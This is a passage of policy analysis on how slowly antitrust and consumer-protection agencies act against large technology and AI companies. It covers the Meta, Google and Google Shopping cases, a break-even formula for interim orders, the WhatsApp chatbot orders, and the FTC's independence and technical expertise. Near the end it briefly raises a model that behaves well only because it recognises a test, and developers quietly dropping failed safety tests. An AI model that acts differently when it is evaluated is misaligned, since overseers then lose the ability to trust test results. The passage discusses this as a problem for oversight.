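The FTC still maintains that Meta held an illegal monopoly for more than a decade. If that is right, users had several years of weaker competition before TikTok arrived, and its arrival did not undo that harm. Boasberg did not need to decide whether Meta had been a monopolist earlier, so his judgment does not settle the question. The case is good evidence that delay can destroy a remedy, but it gives little indication of how much harm the delay did.

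The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (Koenig, 2026) reports the agency's argument that Judge Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case reached trial. The agency was still pressing the appeal in October, though observers expected the ruling to be hard to overturn. Under Boasberg's rule, a company in any fast-moving market, not just social media, can benefit the longer a case lasts.

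### United States v. Google

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020 over the billions of dollars it paid Apple and others every year to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He decided on the remedy on 2 September 2025, almost five years after the suit began.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime, and Mehta wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case". He thought that AI companies, with their technology and enormous funding, were better placed to challenge Google than almost any ordinary search engine had been for decades. This was one reason he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement. But he also extended the remedy to AI. Google may not make exclusive deals for its Gemini assistant, and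 AI companies can qualify for some of the search data that Google must share.

The Google case is stronger evidence of harm from delay than the Meta case, because the court found that Google had broken the law, and Google kept its default deals while the case ran. State enforcers say that without a ban on paying for default status, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google denies wrongdoing and says that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). People who trust the market can also argue that ChatGPT threatened Google more in three years than the government did in five.

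The delay also improved the order in one respect. A judge writing it in 2021 would probably have covered search engines but not AI assistants, which would have left Google free to sign exclusive deals for Gemini.

Both sides have appealed, and they jointly asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Six years after the suit, they are still arguing about what Google must do to carry out the order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the enforcers want measures beyond anything the court imagined.

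Breakups have been especially hard to win. A judge in Virginia refused to split up Google's advertising business in a separate case, which left the two federal agencies "0-3" in attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

### Google Shopping

The European Commission opened its case on Google's shopping service in November 2010. Price comparison websites, including a small British one called Foundem, had complained that Google pushed them down its search results and put its own service at the top. The Commission spent years trying to negotiate a settlement, gave up, and fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017. Google lost an appeal in 2021 and its final appeal in September 2024, almost fourteen years after the case began.

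The Commission found that visits to some rival sites had suddenly dropped by 85 percent in Britain and up to 92 percent in Germany. Foundem closed in 2016, so the order to treat rivals equally came a year too late to help it. Larger rivals could at least sue for damages. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million to Idealo, a German comparison site, though Google rejected the ruling and said it would appeal.

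Of the long cases against large platforms, the European case against Google gives the best evidence that delay did harm, because a complainant went out of business while it waited. Google's side also has respectable arguments. The FTC closed its inquiry into similar conduct in January 2013, concluding that Google had probably changed its results to improve them for users. Google also argued that shoppers were going straight to Amazon, in which case many comparison sites would have shrunk anyway. The European courts upheld the finding that Google had broken the law, but nobody can say how many of the sites would have survived if Google had treated them fairly.

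### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI

The FTC's 2023 inquiry into OpenAI, over ChatGPT's false statements and a leak of users' data, is harder to draw a lesson from. After 41 months, the agency had neither filed a complaint nor said the inquiry was over.

OpenAI fixed the software bug behind the leak within days, and later models make fewer factual errors. Commercial pressure may have solved both problems, FTC staff may have found nothing illegal, or the agency may have let a strong case weaken through delay. An outsider cannot tell which is true without access to the FTC's files.

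Lawyers learned what the FTC expected on data security by reading its complaints, but the agency has published nothing from its 2023 inquiry into OpenAI that other AI developers could learn from. The break-ins of 2026 had little to do with the questions the FTC asked in 2023, so it would be unfair to blame the agency for them. But a security order in 2024 could have required OpenAI to monitor its systems better and notify victims promptly, and both duties would have helped after the Medicare breach.

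Old orders can also be slow to change. In May 2023, the FTC proposed tightening its $5 billion privacy settlement with Meta. In November 2026, the two were in court disputing who has authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. An agency that signs a consent order with an AI developer could face the same dispute when it wants to update the terms.

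### These durations beside the pace of AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reported in September 2026 that the leading score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score would rise by about 70 points during a five-year case. That is three and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, whose scores Epoch fixed at 130 and 150 to set the scale.

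The table converts the length of each proceeding into points at the same rate. The conversion only illustrates the time, since the index did not exist when most of these cases began.

| Proceeding | Period | Length | Points at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FTC v. Meta*, suit to judgment | December 2020 to November 2025 | 4 years 11 months | 69 |
| *United States v. Google*, suit to remedy | October 2020 to September 2025 | 4 years 10 months | 68 |
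| Google Shopping, opening to fine | November 2010 to June 2017 | 6 years 7 months | 92 |
| FTC inquiry into OpenAI, so far | July 2023 to December 2026 | 3 years 5 months | 48 |
| EU interim order on WhatsApp, opening to order | December 2025 to June 2026 | 6 months | 7 |
| Italian interim order on WhatsApp, opening to order | November to December 2025 | 29 days | 1 |

The rate may be too low, because Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend. But some guardrails, such as a duty to notify victims, go out of date much more slowly than the models do. A slow agency can therefore do more about how a company behaves than about how it builds a particular model.

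### Research on the timing of antitrust action

Economists have studied the timing of antitrust action mostly through mergers and monopoly cases. In *Ex Ante or Ex Post Competition Policy?* (2011), Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren consider when an agency should judge a merger. An agency that decides beforehand has to predict the effects. If it waits, it can see what happens to prices, but by then the companies have combined their staff and systems, and separating them is expensive. For example, the FTC let the Instagram deal through in 2012 based on a prediction. When it returned with better evidence, it had to ask a court to undo an eight-year-old merger.

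In *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?* (2003), Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston reviewed the famous American monopoly cases and found little evidence that even the successful ones had lowered prices for consumers. They attributed this partly to how long the cases took. The government sued IBM in 1969, for example, and dropped the case in 1982. Jonathan Baker replied in the same journal that studies of individual cases overlook the main benefit of enforcement, which is deterring other companies from breaking the law. The work on bakers supports his argument, at least for price-fixing, where companies know quite well what the law forbids. Deterrence is probably weaker when companies have to guess what is illegal.

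A late remedy can still do a lot of good. The government sued AT&T, which owned the Bell telephone system, in 1949. A settlement seven years later required the company to license all its existing patents, most of them free of charge. Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that other companies, especially young and small ones, built on Bell's patents and produced more inventions for years afterwards, but only outside telecommunications. Within that industry, Bell's position had already hardened, and it was still powerful enough to shut competitors out.

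### A calculation for acting early

Ottaviani and Wickelgren's trade-off also applies to conduct that an agency could stop at once with a temporary order. Let *q* be the chance that the conduct is harmful, *H* the harm it does each month if so, *D* the number of months of harm that an early order would save, and *C* the cost of the order if the conduct turns out to be harmless. On average, the agency does better by acting early when

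*q* × *H* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose *q* is 0.3, *H* is $10 million and *C* is $80 million. Each month saved is worth 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million on average, and the expected cost of a mistake is 0.7 × $80 million = $56 million. The break-even is about 19 months (56 ÷ 3 ≈ 18.7). If the final decision is a year away, the agency should wait. If it is five years away, an early order saves $180 million on average against an expected cost of $56 million, so the agency should act even though the conduct is probably harmless.

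The result depends on treating *C* as a fixed sum. A mistaken order may instead cost a company money every month it lasts, in which case both sides of the comparison grow with time and the length of the case no longer matters. At $4 million a month, the expected cost of a mistake is $2.8 million a month and the agency should always act early, but at $5 million it is $3.5 million a month and the agency never should. So a long delay does not by itself justify an early order. The agency also has to show that some of the harm is worse than a steady monthly cost, or that following the order would cost the company little.

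An agency learns more about *q* as it investigates, and the formula leaves out this benefit of waiting. If two more months of work would show whether the conduct is harmful, it will often make sense to wait.

### How irreversible harm changes the result

Some damage stays after the conduct stops. Let *L* be the permanent loss that follows if the agency waits and the conduct really is harmful. The condition becomes

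*q* × (*H* × *D* + *L*) > (1 − *q*) × *C*

With the same figures and an *L* of 100, waiting costs an extra 30 on average, so the monthly savings have to cover only the remaining 26. The break-even falls from about 19 months to about 9. If *L* is greater than about 187, the agency should act immediately, even if it expects a final decision next week.

Publishing a frontier model's weights is the clearest example of a step that later enforcement cannot reverse, because no court can get the weights back once people have copied them. If an agency wrongly delays the release by three months, the developer loses three months of business but can then go ahead. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in a 1974 article on environmental policy that when a decision cannot be undone and better information is on its way, it is worth giving something up to keep the choice open.

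Mistaken orders can do permanent damage too. A start-up that has to withdraw its only product for six months may run out of money and never return. *C* may therefore be much higher for a small company than for Google. Since an official could justify any order by imagining a large enough *L*, an agency should have to explain what the permanent loss would be and how the conduct would cause it.

### Interim measures and WhatsApp

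An interim measure is a temporary order that stops or changes conduct while an agency or court decides the case. Two European competition authorities have imposed interim measures over AI chatbots on WhatsApp. Unlike the FTC, they do not need a judge to do this.

Meta lets businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp, which it owns. Until recently, rival AI companies used the same connection to offer their assistants in the app. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced terms that would ban those rivals from 15 January 2026 and leave only its own assistant, Meta AI.

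Italy's competition authority had already been investigating how Meta promoted Meta AI in the app. On 25 November it extended that case to the new terms and began considering an interim measure. On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms at once, before the ban had fully taken effect. According to the Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025), the terms appeared to be an abuse of a dominant position and could do serious and irreparable harm to competition before the investigation ended.

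The European Commission took longer. It opened its own investigation in December 2025 and warned Meta in February 2026 that it might impose interim measures. In March Meta let the rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee was so high that it amounted to another ban. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days. The order came almost eight months after Meta announced the ban and nearly five months after it took effect. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *Meta* that the Italian authority was closing its case because the Commission had extended its investigation to Italy in April.

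To impose interim measures on Meta, the Commission only needed to find that the company had broken competition law "at first sight" and that there was an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). If Meta disobeys, it can be fined up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and face additional daily penalties.

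Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, said in her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that authorities had sometimes acted too slowly in earlier digital markets, and that without the order this market might have "tipped" before the investigation finished. In effect, she was arguing that *L* is large. She also argued that *C* is small, since Meta only has to "go back to what they were doing" until January. The order lasts until the final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first. With the illustrative figures, an order that prevents 36 months of harm is worth making if the chance of the conduct being harmful is above about 18 percent, even without any permanent loss.

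Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that it lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). That is a fair point about the richest beneficiaries, but if Meta eventually wins, the fees it lost can be estimated, whereas a small rival that had lost its users would be hard to rebuild. The Commission's full decision, published in October, also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

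Meta appealed in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission has issued few such orders, with mixed results. In 2001 it ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, to license to its rivals the map of German sales areas on which its data relied. According to the law firm Steptoe, a court suspended the order within months because the legal reasoning was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order. It did not impose another interim measure until 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom, and closed that case a year later when Broadcom accepted binding commitments. Steptoe thinks the Commission has an easier argument against Meta than usual, because Meta withdrew access it had already given.

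These powers protect competition, so the Commission could not use them to hold back a model for being unsafe. But another Italian agency has used an emergency order to obtain safeguards. On 30 March 2023, ten days after ChatGPT leaked some users' data, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check, a clearer privacy notice and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The FTC began asking about the same leak more than two months later.

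The costs of the Italian order seem to have been modest. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the work of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Output fell by around half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while more Italians used tools that bypass such blocks.

Ribera's order was easy for Meta to follow because it restored something the company already did. If a frontier developer dropped a safeguard, such as OpenAI's ban on live internet access during frontier training, an agency could likewise order it to restore the safeguard while the case continued. The developer would have trouble arguing that this was impossible. An order to build a new kind of containment would be much harder to justify within weeks, because the agency would first have to know that the containment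 worked.

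## Whether the agencies are independent and expert enough

An agency that can act within weeks can also make a bad decision in that time. Officials may have their own reasons to go easy on a company or to punish it, especially if someone can fire them for an unwelcome decision. They may also know too little to tell a good safeguard from a useless one. Supporters of enforcement generally assume that officials would set better guardrails than a company that profits from weak ones, and either problem would weaken that assumption.

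### The president's power to remove commissioners

In 1914 Congress gave each of the FTC's five commissioners a seven-year term and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt fired Commissioner William Humphrey in 1933 without claiming any of these reasons. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) that Roosevelt had no right to fire him, and for the next ninety years commissioners could vote against the White House and keep their jobs.

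President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts held that the FTC uses executive power when it writes rules, decides cases and sues companies. He reasoned that the Constitution gives that power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the people who use it for him. The Court overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

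The majority responds to fears of political control by arguing that such control makes an agency accountable, because voters who cannot remove a commissioner can still punish a president whose commissioners do a bad job. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies had ever been above politics, since many had paid more attention to Congress instead. His argument has some force for AI, because voters did not choose the executives who now set most of the guardrails.

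Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

Accountability to voters works better for general priorities than for individual cases. Voters can judge whether the FTC should spend more effort on chatbots for children, but they have little way of knowing why it dropped an investigation into one developer, because the FTC keeps investigations confidential and often closes them without an announcement. Voters also weigh many other issues in a presidential election, and Trump cannot run again.

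The decision also affects proposals for a new AI regulator. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An agency that Congress created in 2027 would have no such tradition, so the president could probably fire its leaders too, even if it had a separate source of funds.

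Congress could still make political control harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before an agency may act. Because no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may come from one party, the president would have to nominate at least one person from outside his party if the FTC needed four members to act. He could still fire that person, but the agency could not act until he found a replacement. A president who wanted a passive FTC, however, could leave the seat empty. Trump could also veto such a bill.

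### A commission with two members

The FTC has only two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. Melissa Holyoak, who dissented with Ferguson in the Rytr case, left to become a federal prosecutor in Utah. Trump nominated David MacNeil, founder of a car mat company, for her seat but withdrew him in November 2026. Trump then nominated Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau. Mufarrige had a Senate hearing on 1 December, as the administration tried to fill posts before Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Godoy (2026), in *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*.

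Dayen (2026), in *Former Subprime Auto Lender Tapped for FTC*, objects that Mufarrige once ran a business in Houston that sold used cars on high-interest loans to people with poor credit. His record at the FTC gives a different impression, since the agency has sued Uber, Live Nation and Dollar General over alleged deception during his time there. He also knows the agency's consumer protection work well, which is useful for judging a case against an AI developer. But he would be a third Republican on a commission with no Democrats.

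A minority member cannot block a decision but can explain publicly what is wrong with it. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter from the think tank to the two commissioners, quotes a Republican former head of the federal energy regulator who said that "the prospect of a dissent" had curbed any desire to exceed the agency's legal authority. A good dissent shows a court where the majority went wrong. Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case gave the reasons that the FTC adopted a year later, when he was chair. The commission now has no member from the other party who could write such a dissent against him.

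The Rytr order lasted only a year, and the president's power to remove commissioners makes such reversals easier. A new president no longer has to wait for commissioners' terms to end and can replace them all at once. A twenty-year consent order may therefore protect people only until the next change of administration. Developers who dislike an order have a reason to wait for a friendlier commission, and developers who want stable rules cannot rely on an order to provide them.

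### Khan's warning and the Super Intelligence Force

Lina Khan said in October 2026 that people should take reports of this administration's investigations "with a huge grain of salt". She told ABC News that Ferguson had said very plainly that Trump alone decides what the FTC does. Democratic senators had raised the same concern in April, when they questioned Ferguson and Meador about their independence at a hearing. *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* (Lima-Strong, 2026) describes the hearing as contentious at times.

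On the day of Khan's remark, Trump named Ferguson to help lead the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the intelligence director. The other two leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The task force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It has no budget or legal powers of its own and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

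Ferguson therefore has two jobs that may conflict. At the FTC he is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, while on the task force he needs their cooperation to make the September accord work. If he sued one of them for falsely claiming to follow the accord, he would also show that the president's accord had failed.

The arrangement has some advantages. Ferguson can learn from intelligence and defence officials who understand cyberattacks better than most consumer protection lawyers do. The companies may also take the task force's requests more seriously because one of its leaders can sue them, although they may tell it less for the same reason.

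Khan's warning does not prove that the investigation is for show. The FTC opened it before the companies signed the accord, and has since demanded testimony from executives. But the agency has not yet accused any of the companies of breaking the law, so it has not shown whether it would embarrass one the president favours. The agency could also be harshest on a company he dislikes. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about that, because it has clashed with the administration over the military use of its models.

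### The policy statement on AI accuracy

The FTC's proposed statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI shows how the White House can shape the agency's work. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, gave the FTC 90 days to explain when section 5 of the FTC Act overrides state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". The agency published a proposal on 7 July 2026, almost four months late, and took comments until 31 July.

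The FTC's proposal treats secretly steering a model towards a political aim as deception, because AI companies have led people to expect the best possible answers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would not treat ordinary mistakes as deception, although a false claim about how often they happen could count as deception. A company that disclosed its model's aims to avoid liability might have to keep disclosing them prominently.

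The proposal would also put pressure on state laws against discrimination by AI. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and a state law makes the developer liable if the rankings unfairly disadvantage one group. The developer adjusts the model to avoid this and tells nobody. Under the proposal, the developer may have deceived the employer, and obeying the state law would not be a defence.

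Bilal Sayyed's answer to the FTC is that a company can obey the state and tell its customers it is doing so. That would usually work here. TechFreedom also points out that section 5 has no language about overriding state law, and that courts have upheld state consumer protection laws unless they cannot operate alongside the federal one. The FTC would have a better argument against a state that required an adjustment and also forbade the company to mention it.

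The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, and was still considering in August whether to adopt the statement, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. Even a final version would only explain how the agency reads the law. In 2024, when he was in the minority, Ferguson himself objected to agencies that announce "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement".

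### Supporters and critics of the statement

America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the policy in full. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have trained their models to present liberal values as neutral truth, and that a reasonable person would not expect this from a model advertised as useful and reliable.

The Cato Institute supports only part of the proposal. It agrees with the FTC that laws like Colorado's threaten free speech, because they push companies to change or withhold lawful answers. But it does not want a federal agency to judge what is true instead. The FTC's earlier deception cases concerned things investigators could measure, such as hidden fees or health claims without scientific support. Like Sayyed, Cato thinks AI companies' slogans are too vague to compare with these.

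Cato also explains how the policy could affect safety measures. After the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model over security concerns, Anthropic rereleased it with filters that send some dangerous questions to weaker models. Users then get a less complete answer than they asked for, which looks like the steering that the FTC condemns. This example is less worrying because the FTC proposed to exempt cybersecurity limits and a company can tell users about the switch. But the exemption might not cover a filter for biology questions as clearly.

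Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. They argue that "accuracy" has a clear meaning for a model that diagnoses disease from scans, because doctors can check its results. The meaning is less clear for a model that assesses job applications, and accuracy makes little sense as a measure of a chatbot's overall behaviour. A newly trained language model only predicts text. Developers must make many choices about tone, values and helpfulness to turn it into a useful assistant, so there is no neutral original version for the FTC to restore.

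The three groups also rely on the First Amendment. They ask readers to imagine the FTC telling newspapers either to stop favouring a political aim over accuracy or to print a prominent disclaimer. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social media companies engage in protected expression when they choose and arrange other people's posts, and the groups argue that developers' choices deserve similar protection. They add that a future commission could use the same power on climate science or vaccine safety. The International Center for Law & Economics shares their constitutional concern.

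The FTC would probably reply that it is only punishing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is persuasive in a narrow kind of case. If a developer advertised its chatbot as politically neutral but secretly instructed it to favour one party's candidates, the FTC could prove the lie without deciding which candidates were better. The reply is unpersuasive if the agency must first decide which account of a historical injustice is correct.

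The proposal also seems to treat companies unevenly. CyberScoop found that Anthropic appears more than half a dozen times in the footnotes, often as an example of bias. The document does not discuss Elon Musk's changes to his company's chatbot, Grok, although he has publicly admitted making them when he disliked its answers. This is the best evidence so far that political preferences are affecting how the agency thinks about AI, though the FTC may still treat the two companies equally when it decides whom to sue.

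These objections apply to only some of what the FTC might do about frontier AI. The three groups accept its authority over companies' security claims, data practices, billing and marketing. An order to keep AI agents out of other people's computers concerns what the agents do, not what opinions a chatbot expresses. A commission under political control could still misuse such an order, but free speech law would be much less of an obstacle to issuing one.

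### Staff, money and technical skill

Ferguson told a House committee in May 2025 that the FTC had about 1,315 employees when he took over and that he planned to cut that to around 1,100, the lowest in ten years. The agency asked for $383.6 million for the 2026 budget year, down from $425.7 million. The FTC's staff enforce more than 80 statutes covering most of the economy, so only a small share can work on AI.

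Very few of the FTC's staff are engineers. The Office of Technology, which Khan opened in February 2023 to help the agency's lawyers with technical questions, started with about a dozen people. Even twice that number would be a small team to oversee half a dozen frontier developers, and the office also has to help with cases on privacy, advertising and online fraud. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though they included lawyers and economists as well as technical specialists.

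Low pay is a more serious obstacle to the FTC's expertise than its small budget. Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's share sale would leave hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each, while most federal salaries cannot exceed about $200,000 a year. The FTC can attract some people who want to do public service, but it will struggle to keep them. The difference in spending exaggerates the difference in expertise, because the FTC does not need to train a model. Anthropic has promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which is enough to fund the whole FTC for about 78 years.

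The agency also has little courtroom experience with AI. TechFreedom found only 13 AI-related consumer protection cases on the FTC's website in March 2026, and apparently none had led to a ruling on whether the company broke the law. Many of the legal theories the FTC would use against a frontier developer are therefore untested, and a company with good lawyers can make the agency spend years defending them.

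How much an agency's expertise matters depends on the guardrail. An ordinary security specialist can check whether a test machine has a route to the internet, and a lawyer can check whether a company notified a victim on time. But it takes rare skills and close access to a model to judge whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test, and the FTC would need outside help with that.

### Borrowing other people's knowledge

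Independent evaluators such as METR are the most obvious source of help. They have tested models from several developers, so they can tell whether one company's methods are unusually weak. The FTC could hire them as experts, the way antitrust agencies hire economists, to draft the tests in a consent order or review the results.

But evaluators usually depend on developers for access. A developer will show METR less if it expects everything it shows to end up in a lawsuit. The FTC has made this worse by investigating METR itself, as Capelouto and Gold reported. The agency may have good reasons, since an evaluator could also mislead the public, but hiring METR as an expert while investigating it will be awkward. The same few people also tend to move between evaluators and developers, so the FTC would have to check for conflicts of interest.

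Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from evaluators and officials. The employees who told Reuters about OpenAI's wiki incident described what executives had known, which no outside test of a model could have shown. An employee can also tell investigators which documents to ask for, which may save them months.

Employees who blow the whistle take a considerable risk. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose their shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that condition, but someone whose shares are worth millions still has a strong reason to stay quiet. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The FTC has no similar programme, and such a programme would have little money to pay out because the agency usually cannot fine a company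 for a first violation. A whistleblower may know only part of what happened or have a grudge, so investigators need other evidence to confirm the account.

The FTC can compel testimony, so it does not have to wait for a volunteer. It can question the engineers who ran a test and the executives who approved a release, and compare their answers with the company's records. Testimony would also help with technical questions, because an engineer can explain under oath what a test measured, what its results left out and which colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

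Investigators still have to know what to ask. If a lawyer asks whether a model passed its safety tests, a witness can truthfully say yes even if the company dropped three tests that the model had failed. Someone who had run such tests would ask for a list of every test the company had tried, with the dates and the reasons for any changes. A few good technologists could make a large difference because they would direct the work of many lawyers.

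An agency also cannot learn from testimony what the company itself does not know. According to Kornbluh, Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". If the FTC asked Anthropic's engineers whether such a model was safe, they might honestly answer that they did not know. The agency would then have to decide whether releasing the model was unfair to consumers, even though neither its own staff nor the developer's could say how likely harm was.
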